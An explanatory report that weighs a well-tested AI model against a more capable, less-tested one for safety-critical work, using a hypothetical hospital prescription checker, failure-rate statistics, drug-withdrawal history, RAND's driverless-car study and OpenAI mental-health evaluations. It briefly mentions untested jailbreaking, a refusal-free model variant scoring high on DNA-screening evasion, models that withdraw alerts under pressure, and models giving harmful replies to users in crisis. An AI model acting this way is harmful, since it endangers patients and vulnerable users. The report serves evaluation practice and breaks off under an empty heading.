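# Choosing Between a Well-Tested AI Model and a More Capable, Less-Tested One for Safety-Critical Use

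## The choice between a tested model and a more capable one

An organisation that wants an AI model for work in which mistakes can injure people often has to choose between an older model with a long test record and a newer, more capable one that few people have tested on that work. The choice depends on how much a test record and general ability are each worth, and on what it would take to find out more before deciding.

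A hypothetical hospital wants a model to read each prescription before the pharmacy fills it and raise an alert if the order is dangerous, such as a tenfold overdose for a child or penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. The hospital's pharmacists have tested Model A on 3,000 prescriptions known to be dangerous, and it missed 6 of them, or 0.2%. Model B is newer and scores higher on general benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. The pharmacists have tested it on 100 dangerous prescriptions so far, and it missed none.

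B has the better raw score, missing 0% of cases against A's 0.2%. But a model that misses 0.2% of cases would get through 100 of them without a miss about 82% of the time (0.998 to the power of 100), so B's perfect score on 100 cases is only weak evidence that it is more accurate than A. B's score is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate near 3%. OpenAI acknowledged the general point about its own new model in September 2026, when it added a note to the accompanying report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This doesn't make B the worse model. Its general scores are some evidence in its favor, and A's 3,000 cases may have left out the prescriptions that should worry the hospital most.

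### The terms, applied to the hospital

Checking prescriptions is a *safety-critical deployment*, meaning a use of a system in which a failure can cause death, injury or serious damage to property, the environment or essential services. The term describes the use, so the same model drafting the hospital's newsletter would not count.

*Capability* is how difficult a task a model can complete, and testers usually measure it by average success on tests. B might recognise a risky combination of five drugs in a patient with failing kidneys where A cannot. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system performs its task under the conditions of use, and a model can score well on capability without being reliable. Suppose a model catches a certain drug interaction in 80% of attempts, each independent of the others. Some testers use pass@k, which allows several attempts and counts a success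 if any one of them is right. With three attempts, the model scores 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The chance that it is right all three times is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The hospital gets one attempt per prescription, so the model's chance of catching the interaction is 80%. A pharmacist who submitted the same order three times would get contradictory answers nearly half the time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using mean accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

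An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do, or does when it fails. Running B on 100 dangerous prescriptions tests what it can do. Evaluators need a separate test to learn whether B tends to withdraw an alert when a doctor insists, and another to learn whether it reports an error or silently approves everything when the drug database goes offline.

The *failure rate* is the probability that one use of the system ends in a particular kind of failure, and both the use and the kind of failure need to be defined. A misses an estimated 0.2% of dangerous prescriptions. If one prescription in 100 is dangerous, that is 2 misses in every 100,000 prescriptions it reads, and a vendor who quotes the second figure makes A look a hundred times safer. False alarms are another kind of failure, with their own rate. The hospital can't estimate that rate from its results so far because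 every test case was dangerous, and a program that raised an alert on every order would also have missed none of the 100.

*Operating conditions* are the inputs, users, tools and environment for which the hospital approves the system, together with how often each occurs. A change in these frequencies can raise the overall miss rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose that 150 of A's 3,000 cases involved children, and that 3 of its 6 misses were among them. A then missed 2% of children's cases and about 0.1% of adults'. In a hospital where children account for 40% of dangerous prescriptions, its overall miss rate would be close to 0.9%, over four times the 0.2% across the original 3,000 cases.

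### What coverage consists of

*Evaluation coverage* is how many of the relevant tasks, conditions, users and hazards have been tested for a given model version, and how deeply. It has several parts, although people talk about a model being "well tested" as if this were a single quantity. A model can therefore be tested thoroughly in some respects and not at all in others.

Tasks are the most obvious. Overdoses, allergies and drug interactions are different tasks, so testing a model on 3,000 overdose cases gives the hospital little evidence of how it handles allergies. Hazards are the ways the work can end in harm. Some don't correspond to any task, such as the database outage above or a line in a patient's notes that the model mistakes for an instruction, so a tester can cover many tasks and still leave a hazard untested. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know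 and can do in biology, had a week to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ran four sets of expert questions and a range of multi-step laboratory and design tasks, but reported that it had not systematically assessed jailbreaking, the use of crafted requests to get around a model's safeguards. It was therefore unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

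Tests may also fail to match the conditions and users a model will meet in the hospital. If the pharmacists tested each model on single, neatly typed orders, they know little about how it will perform on a ward where staff paste in half a page of notes and then argue with the alert. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, criticised safety tests because a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In the hospital, the later turns might come from a nurse who tells the model that the consultant has already approved the dose.

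Language models can give different answers to identical inputs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, partly because providers process requests in batches. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends several trials per test item. It also recommends *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting instructions and settings to find out what the model can actually do. Without it, the comparison may be unfair to B, since a prompt that the hospital refined for A may suit B badly. Testers should tune on one set of cases and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though a tester with a very large set can tune on a smaller share. That split would leave only 20 or 30 of B's 100 cases for the final score. If the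 pharmacists instead adjusted B's prompt until it got all 100 right, the perfect score would mostly reflect those adjustments.

It also matters who ran the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and supply missing expertise. But outside assessors are not always fully independent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR, a testing nonprofit, disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with those companies. It adds that Accenture, whose staff are to work as evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. As safeguards, SecureBio says it accepts no funding that depends on its results and keeps some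 tasks private so that it can check whether models do suspiciously better on tasks that others have seen.

Last, the version people deploy may not be the version they tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives an example from June 2026, in which testers asked for genetic sequences that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused outright, but a variant of the same model without its trained refusals set a new high score on the task. Someone who knew only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" could not tell which result applied. Smaller differences also matter. Two providers may serve the same model at different numerical precision or with different limits on input length, and the Network warns that its capabilities can then differ materially. The hospital has to record the version, the provider and the settings, or it will not know which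 system its 3,000 cases are evidence about.

Two models can have the same number of test results but very different coverage. Suppose the hospital obtains 3,000 results for B as well. A's results come from 3,000 different prescriptions across twelve wards, run once each and marked by the hospital's own pharmacists. B's come from 300 overdose cases on one adult ward, which the vendor's staff ran ten times each on a preview version. B's results are better evidence of consistency, but they provide no evidence about allergies, and another thousand repeats of the same 300 cases wouldn't provide any.

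### Why new models outrun their tests

The hospital could test B more, but new models come out faster than it can test them. SecureBio had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a limited group on June 26, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra appeared on September 3. That is three leading models from one developer in about five months. If the hospital's pharmacists can prepare and mark ten cases each working day, 3,000 cases will take them 300 working days, well over a year. By then B will be the older model with the long record, and the hospital will have a newer Model C to consider.

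The outside testers who work with developers are under even more pressure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get far less time, and that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days and cut the scope of its work to fit, but got only four. An official at Palisade Research, another testing group, said that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

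In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* collected similar accounts. Some testers had days instead of the weeks they used to get. They often shared one connection to the model with other testing groups, and its usage caps ruled out large test runs. Costs were also rising. The head of the testing company EquiStamp said a harder hacking benchmark would require him to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed most of this to access being voluntary, which means "you have to stay on their good side."

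In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had tested GPT-4 for six months, was giving testers of its o3 model only days. One of those testers called this "reckless", a word repeated in the title of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that some tests ran on checkpoints, intermediate versions of models still in training. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. A month later, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimated that thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities costs millions a year.

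OpenAI's point about automation has some merit, because calendar days are a poor measure of how much testing gets done. In its week with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran its question sets at least ten times, and three of its scientists spent some 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. But Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run tests that failed. They therefore run the tests that already exist, and hazards for which nobody has yet built a test go unexamined. Those hazards may matter more as models improve. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues for a compulsory waiting period that could grow from 10 days towards 90, because more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out quickly. During a longer window, however, the developer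 may keep changing the model, and the testers then finish a careful study of a version that nobody will deploy.

Most of these pre-release tests concern weapons and hacking, so the hospital learns almost nothing from them about how the model handles prescriptions. But the hospital can keep testing after release for as long as it can spare the pharmacists and the vendor keeps that version available.

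The hospital might choose A because it has measured A's miss rate and can plan around it, while B's could be many times higher. It might choose B if it believes that a more capable model probably makes fewer mistakes on difficult orders and that A's known misses will keep harming patients while the hospital waits. Others would first spend the money on *evaluation infrastructure*, the reusable tools and staff for testing (task sets, simulators, graders, monitoring, incident records and the people who run them), which could be used for A, B and later models. Or the hospital could start using B now, but only for the kinds of prescription on which it has tested B well, and leave the rest to A and the pharmacists.

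## The case for the better-tested model

Safety engineers who would choose A believe that an organisation may claim only as much safety as its evidence supports. The hospital has far less evidence about B, so they can prefer A without believing that B is worse.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose B misses a fraction p of dangerous prescriptions. It then catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and gets through n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the cases are independent and resemble the ones the hospital will meet. The *upper bound* is the miss rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

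(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the answer is about 3/n unless the sample is small. For B's 100 cases, the exact formula gives 2.95% and 3/n gives 3%.

Doctors call the shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in a sample larger than 30. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* starts with a hypothetical hospital in almost the same position as we are with B. The hospital moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitors, and the first 100 come to no harm. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

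The pharmacists found 6 misses in A's 3,000 cases, so its upper bound is the miss rate at which 6 or fewer would happen only 5% of the time. That is about 0.39%, roughly double the observed 0.2%. To match that bound, B would need roughly 760 cases without a miss, or 660 more than it has. At ten cases a day, that would take 66 working days, about three months. If B missed one case along the way, it would need about 1,200 cases in total.

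### Where testing runs out

The same arithmetic limits what A's record proves. Even if none of A's six misses in 3,000 cases could have killed a patient, the upper bound on its rate of potentially fatal misses would still be 0.1%. A hospital with 5,000 dangerous prescriptions a year could not rule out five such misses annually.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how much worse the problem gets at the airliner standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion further hours must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000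 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to 114 years. The obstacle is what they call the "paucity of evidence", which better statistics wouldn't fix.

Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from one control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

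A developer's good history is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good products that is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance that the next one falls short. Even this assumes that the new product is the same sort of thing as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. (How far evidence about one version of an AI model carries over to the next is a question of its own.)

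This argument doesn't favor old technology in general. Littlewood and Strigini note that some space projects use relatively old, slow computers, partly because certification takes so long, but that faster machines might allow better programming. They wanted a way to quantify that tradeoff and didn't think anyone had one.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a *prior belief* and update it with the test results. But the prior must give a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify all of those probabilities. When a test produces few or no failures, the parts of the prior that the assessor made up for convenience can determine the conclusion.

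*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by working only from beliefs that the assessor can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. Their assessor states a probability θ that the car meets its design goal, a fatality rate of at most ε per mile. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method picks the one that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test. If the car has had no fatalities, that prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. A car only slightly worse than p is the hardest kind of unsafe car for a test to expose. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is:

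θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the rate for American human drivers in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and set the car's design goal, ε, a hundred times lower. For 95% confidence that the car's rate is below p, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality, or 3/p. With the Bayesian method, an assessor who was already 90% sure that the car met its design goal needs 69 million, and one who was 10% sure needs 476 million. Classical confidence describes how reliably the test would expose a bad car, whereas Bayesian confidence is the probability that this car is good. No number of fatality-free miles can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

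The hospital can do the same calculation. Suppose B's design goal is a miss rate of 0.04%, and the pharmacists want 95% confidence that B is within A's bound of 0.39%. If they are 90% sure beforehand that B meets its goal, they need about 210 clean cases, and B already has 100. If they are only 10% sure, they need about 1,450. Being 90% sure, if justified, would cut the remaining work from three months to about eleven days.

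So much depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, or from a simple backup system that has no machine learning and can be verified by established engineering methods. A high score on general benchmarks doesn't provide either kind of evidence.

### The costs of choosing wrongly

Safety engineers also point out that switching too early could do more harm than waiting unnecessarily. In the three months it takes to bring B up to 760 cases, a hospital with 5,000 dangerous prescriptions a year will see about 1,250 of them. A should miss two or three. If B is actually perfect, the hospital could have caught those two or three by switching today. But if B's true miss rate is 3%, switching today would mean missing about 37.

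These are the two ends of the range, and the comparison doesn't account for how likely each is. It also depends on A being good. If A missed 5% of dangerous prescriptions, waiting three months would lead to about 62 misses, and the argument for waiting would no longer hold.

The hospital can also correct one mistake more easily than the other. If it keeps A and later learns that B is better, it can switch in the spring. If it switches to B too early, it may not discover the mistake until a patient has taken the drug and fallen ill, because staff are unlikely to notice a missing alert. Even then, a doctor may blame the illness on something else.

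### Guarding against failures the hospital knows about

The pharmacists can learn from A's six misses, three of which involved children. If A were equally good with children and adults, three or more of the six would fall among the few children's cases only about once in 450 times. The hospital can therefore send every child's prescription to a pharmacist and use A only for adults' prescriptions, where its miss rate is about 0.1%. A hospital that treats many children would gain the most from this, though its pharmacists would have much more to read. If A overlooks allergies that staff type into the free-text notes, training nurses to enter them in the allergy field may also help.

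With B, the pharmacists have no misses to study, so they can't tell which prescriptions to keep away from it.

Some safeguards don't depend on knowing a model's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that don't need near-perfect software. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Designers who need a lower failure rate have to add separate safety mechanisms. The hospital could run a conventional program with fixed dose limits alongside the model. If the program caught 95% of the overdoses that A missed, only one in twenty of those would get past both.

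But the pharmacists can't infer the 95% from the program's general record. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. The pharmacists would have to test the model and the program as a pair. A dose checker would also protect patients from B's mistakes, so A's advantage is that the pharmacists can design guards for its particular weaknesses. But they can't design a guard for a *blind spot*, a kind of failure that the existing tests can't reveal, and A may have blind spots too.

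### What happened with new medicines

Medicine has decades of data on how long serious problems take to emerge after a product passes its tests. In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002) tracked 548 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10.2%) had acquired a new black box warning, which alerts doctors to a serious risk, or had left the market for safety reasons. Many of the 548 had been on sale for only a few years, and after allowing for that, the researchers estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of getting such a warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, and half of the warnings and withdrawals combined came within seven.

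Clinical trials miss these harms because they are often too small and too short, and because they enrol selected patients. Doctors then prescribe the drug to patients unlike those in the trials. The FDA approved cisapride for adults with night-time acid reflux, but many paediatricians gave it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died. Lasser and colleagues concluded that doctors should "avoid using new drugs when older, similarly efficacious agents are available."

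Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, turned this into a rule. According to its own account in NPS MedicineWise's *The seven year rule for safer prescribing*, the group began advising patients in 1999 to wait five years before taking a new drug. It extended the wait to seven years after the 2002 study, in which 94% of the withdrawals had occurred by then. It makes an exception for rare breakthrough drugs with a documented advantage over older ones. The rule was still in use in December 2024, when Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Recent postings* listed a newly approved epinephrine nasal spray as "Do Not Use for Seven Years".

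Seven years is a fairly arbitrary cutoff, since half of the changes in the 2002 study came later. The Hospitalist describes a larger study by Lasser and her colleagues, covering 748 drugs, in which half of the black box warnings appeared only after 12 years. Problems can also emerge much sooner. Accelerated approval lets a drug reach patients on earlier evidence, and *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020 later drew FDA safety action, with the first action coming after a median of 2.2 years. Most of those actions were new warnings and precautions, a milder category than the 2002 study counted, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.

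The most useful comparison for choosing between the two models would be between drugs that had more testing and drugs that had less. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) comes closest. It compared drugs from before and after a 1992 law that sped up approval, and found 21.2 new black box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs before the law and 26.7 after it. The study could not establish that the law caused the increase.

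The FDA said the 2002 study overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). The study's figures show how late people discover harms without showing that new drugs harm more patients than old ones, and they leave out the patients whom a new drug would have helped during the wait. Most new drugs never got a serious warning. A seven-year wait also wouldn't suit AI, because it would restrict the hospital to models from 2019. But the reason for waiting still applies, because rare harms become visible only after many people have used a product while someone tracked what happened to them.

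### Who argues this about AI

Khlaaf and Myers West made a version of this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute in April 2025. They write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, and object to developers who offer general capability tests as evidence of safety. They argue that safety-critical systems "cannot be substantiated without application-specific requirements". Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, rather than certifying vehicles in general. B's main advantage over A is its general benchmark score, which is the kind of evidence they reject as proof of safety.

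Khlaaf and Myers West also set out the *safety integrity levels* that engineers use to classify how often a safety function may fail when needed. Level 1 covers failure probabilities of 1% to 10%, level 2 covers 0.1% to 1%, and levels 3 and 4 are each ten times stricter than the one before. A's upper bound of 0.39% falls within level 2, and B's 2.95% falls within level 1. A formal assessment would examine much more than a test score, but on this evidence alone the hospital could defend a level 2 claim for A and not for B.

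In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, published by the World Economic Forum, Teo (2026) warns businesses against "treating capability as a substitute for evidence." Teo and a co-author tested four combinations of models on the same 44 supplier invoices. The premium combination resolved 91% without human help, a budget one 95%, and a mid-priced one 100%. Every failure involved spotting duplicate invoices, where the strongest model hesitated over borderline matches that a more limited model flagged.

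The experiment is small, as Teo acknowledges. The premium combination failed on four invoices and the mid-priced one on none, but if four failures were split at random between the two, all four would fall on the premium one about 6% of the time. By the formula above, even the perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 6.6%. Invoice errors also don't injure anyone. The result is a reason not to assume that the most capable model will do best on a narrow task. Teo advises testing every candidate on the job itself, and a hospital that followed this advice would keep testing B.

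Carchidi (2026) takes a stricter position in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*. He argues that benchmark scores have risen "without concomitant improvements in real-world reliability", and that even the most capable models are not safe to run unsupervised where failures cause harm. A would fail his standard too, because he wants guarantees of performance and a measured miss rate of 0.2% isn't a guarantee. On his view, the hospital should use neither model without a pharmacist checking its work.

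### Lack of evidence and evidence of danger

B's supporters can fairly object that nobody has seen it miss a dangerous prescription. The 3% reflects how little the pharmacists have tested B, and even a perfect model would get the same figure after 100 clean cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* concedes that the rule of three, which it discusses in the context of drug regulation, can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people use them in decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A hospital that treated 3% as B's actual miss rate might turn down a model that would have saved lives.

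Safety engineers can accept this, because they claim only that the hospital can't yet say B is as safe as A. An absence of failures is stronger evidence of safety the harder someone has looked for them. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which no one reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered, burglaries are at most rare, but if only 10% have answered, there could still be many. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thorough its detection methods were, and how many patients it followed and for how long. With only 100 cases, B's record is weak on the second point.

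The hospital can also follow the advice to be candid and use its best estimate of each miss rate instead of the upper bound. If it treats every possible rate as equally likely before testing, the expected rate after x misses in n cases is (x + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 0.98% for B and 0.23% for A, so A still has the lower expected rate.

A different starting belief can reverse this. Suppose the pharmacists have good reason to think B misses about 1 dangerous prescription in 1,000, and hold that belief as firmly as if they had already watched it handle 1,000 cases. After B's 100 clean cases, their estimate would fall only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, which is less than half of A's. They would then be choosing B almost entirely because of what they believed before testing it.

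## The case for the more capable model

People who would choose B argue first that A leaves some patients at risk now. In a hospital with 5,000 dangerous prescriptions a year, A misses about 10, and it will keep missing them at that rate while the pharmacists test B. Safety engineers say the hospital can switch in the spring if B proves better. B's supporters reply that this would be too late for patients injured before then.

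### Adding up the harm

A test report lists what the tested model got wrong. It doesn't list the injuries a better model would have prevented, so B's supporters count both:

expected harm = (uses × failure rate × severity) + benefits forgone

*Severity* is the average harm per failure. *Benefits forgone* are the harms that another available model would have prevented, excluding any already counted as failures.

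The first part is easy to work out for A, which misses 10 dangerous prescriptions a year. If one miss in five injures a patient, that makes two injuries. The second part is harder to see, because the pharmacists tested A only on prescriptions they already knew to be dangerous. Suppose another 100 patients a year receive combinations of drugs that nobody at the hospital recognises as risky. If B would flag half of these, and one in five of the flagged orders would otherwise have injured someone, keeping A would mean 10 more injuries a year, five times as many as its known misses cause.

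These numbers are invented, and a real estimate of the benefits forgone would also involve guesswork, because the hospital can count A's misses but not what B would have caught. Someone who favors B could guess too high. More capable models also don't always fail less often. To get a better estimate, the pharmacists could give B past prescriptions that harmed patients and count how many it flags, as long as they also count its false alarms.

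### RAND's study of driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated the harm caused by waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared letting companies sell the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with making companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates how many people would die on American roads each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions. These include how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars become safer, how fast driverless cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model calculates the deaths that would follow from these assumptions but doesn't predict whether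 they will hold.

Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures for autonomous vehicles. Releasing the vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long term, and in nearly all of them over the short term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the savings at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

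RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles driven by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are already nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of all miles within 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

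The initial 10% safety advantage contributes very little to these totals. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so driverless cars that covered 5% of all miles and were 10% safer would save about 185 lives a year. Over 50 years, early release saves an average of 22,000 lives a year, so nearly all of the benefit comes later, when the cars are common and much safer. Cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 185 extra deaths a year at first, but releasing them early could still save lives overall if they improved fast enough.

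Kalra and Groves expected the cars to improve as more of them were driven, because the software learns from experience on the road. They found that waiting did about as well as early release only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

The hospital's situation differs in both respects. Drivers replace their cars slowly, so a late start in sales delays the benefits for decades. Waiting three months to adopt B would delay its benefits by only three months, because the hospital can move every ward to it in a day. B also may not improve through use at the hospital, since the vendor may never see the pharmacists' corrections. If the vendor does use them, the result will be a new version with its own short test record.

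The study also assumes that the new system is already safer than what it replaces, which the hospital doesn't know about B. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to establish how safe the cars were before wide use. B's supporters can use this as an argument against waiting for proof. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research that road tests would take decades or longer to prove the cars safe, so a rule requiring proof before release might keep them off the road that long. That argument is weaker for B, because the pharmacists could match A's upper bound in about three months.

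Kalra thought the right point to start selling was "probably somewhere in between", rather than 10%, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. Groves warns in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* that the whole technology might be put "on ice for 20 years". RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and said this had no influence on the report.

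### GPT-4o's long record

A model can build up a long track record while doing harm that nobody is measuring, as OpenAI's GPT-4o may have done. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days from May 2024 and was the default model for 451 of them.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. That month, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in early October and then published a more detailed comparison, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about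 self-harm and suicide, 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the model, and 39% fewer in conversations about other serious mental health problems, such as psychosis and mania.

On these figures, GPT-4o was about twice as likely as a weeks-old version of GPT-5 to give a bad answer in the hardest conversations about suicide. But OpenAI made the measurements itself and had an interest in showing that its new model was better. It also wrote the definition of an undesired answer, and the clinicians who applied it agreed only 71–77% of the time. Because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, the results don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40 bad answers in 100 to 19, or from 4 to 2.

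Outside tests have given conflicting results about which model is safer. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got more dangerous responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, especially about suicide and self-harm.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, was better than the older GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding harmful advice. The researchers ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on several models and had an AI judge score every reply out of 10. GPT-5-mini scored 9.20 for recognising a crisis, against 8.41 for GPT-4o, and 9.28 for avoiding harmful advice, against 9.70. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while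 GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for the safety of its advice, and GPT-4o scored 9.68. The judge ran on a platform that belongs to the first author's company, and the researchers had no human ratings to check its scores against.

Which model is safer depends on how severe each kind of failure is. Keeman and Keeman weighted crisis detection at 30% and advice safety at 20%, and found no significant difference between the models' overall scores. A helpline for suicidal teenagers would weight missed crises more heavily and might prefer GPT-5-mini, while a service that answers questions about medication might prefer GPT-4o.

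Long use didn't settle any of this, partly because a person in crisis can't judge whether the model has noticed, as Keeman and Keeman point out. OpenAI also reports in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that its tests for emotional reliance and mental health (signs of psychosis or mania) didn't exist when it launched the August version of GPT-5. When it later ran them on that version, 50.7% of responses passed for emotional reliance and 27.3% for mental health. The October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

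OpenAI had built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version's low scores were to be expected. The scores still weaken the case for B as well as the case for A, because the August version was the newer and more capable model at the time and it still needed months of work with clinicians on these problems.

### What followed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and brought it back after paying subscribers objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the backlash. About 27% expressed some attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other users relied on it for work, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

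In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that business customers could keep it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and concluded that a model's technical successor isn't necessarily an effective replacement in the eyes of its users.

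The posts can't show whether users came to more or less harm after the switch. They show that people liked GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence that it was safe. Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference in empathy scores, although many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. The posts also suggest a risk in switching to B. Nurses who have learned how A words its alerts may misread B's for a while, and the hospital should count any resulting injuries against B.

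### Fixes that older versions don't get

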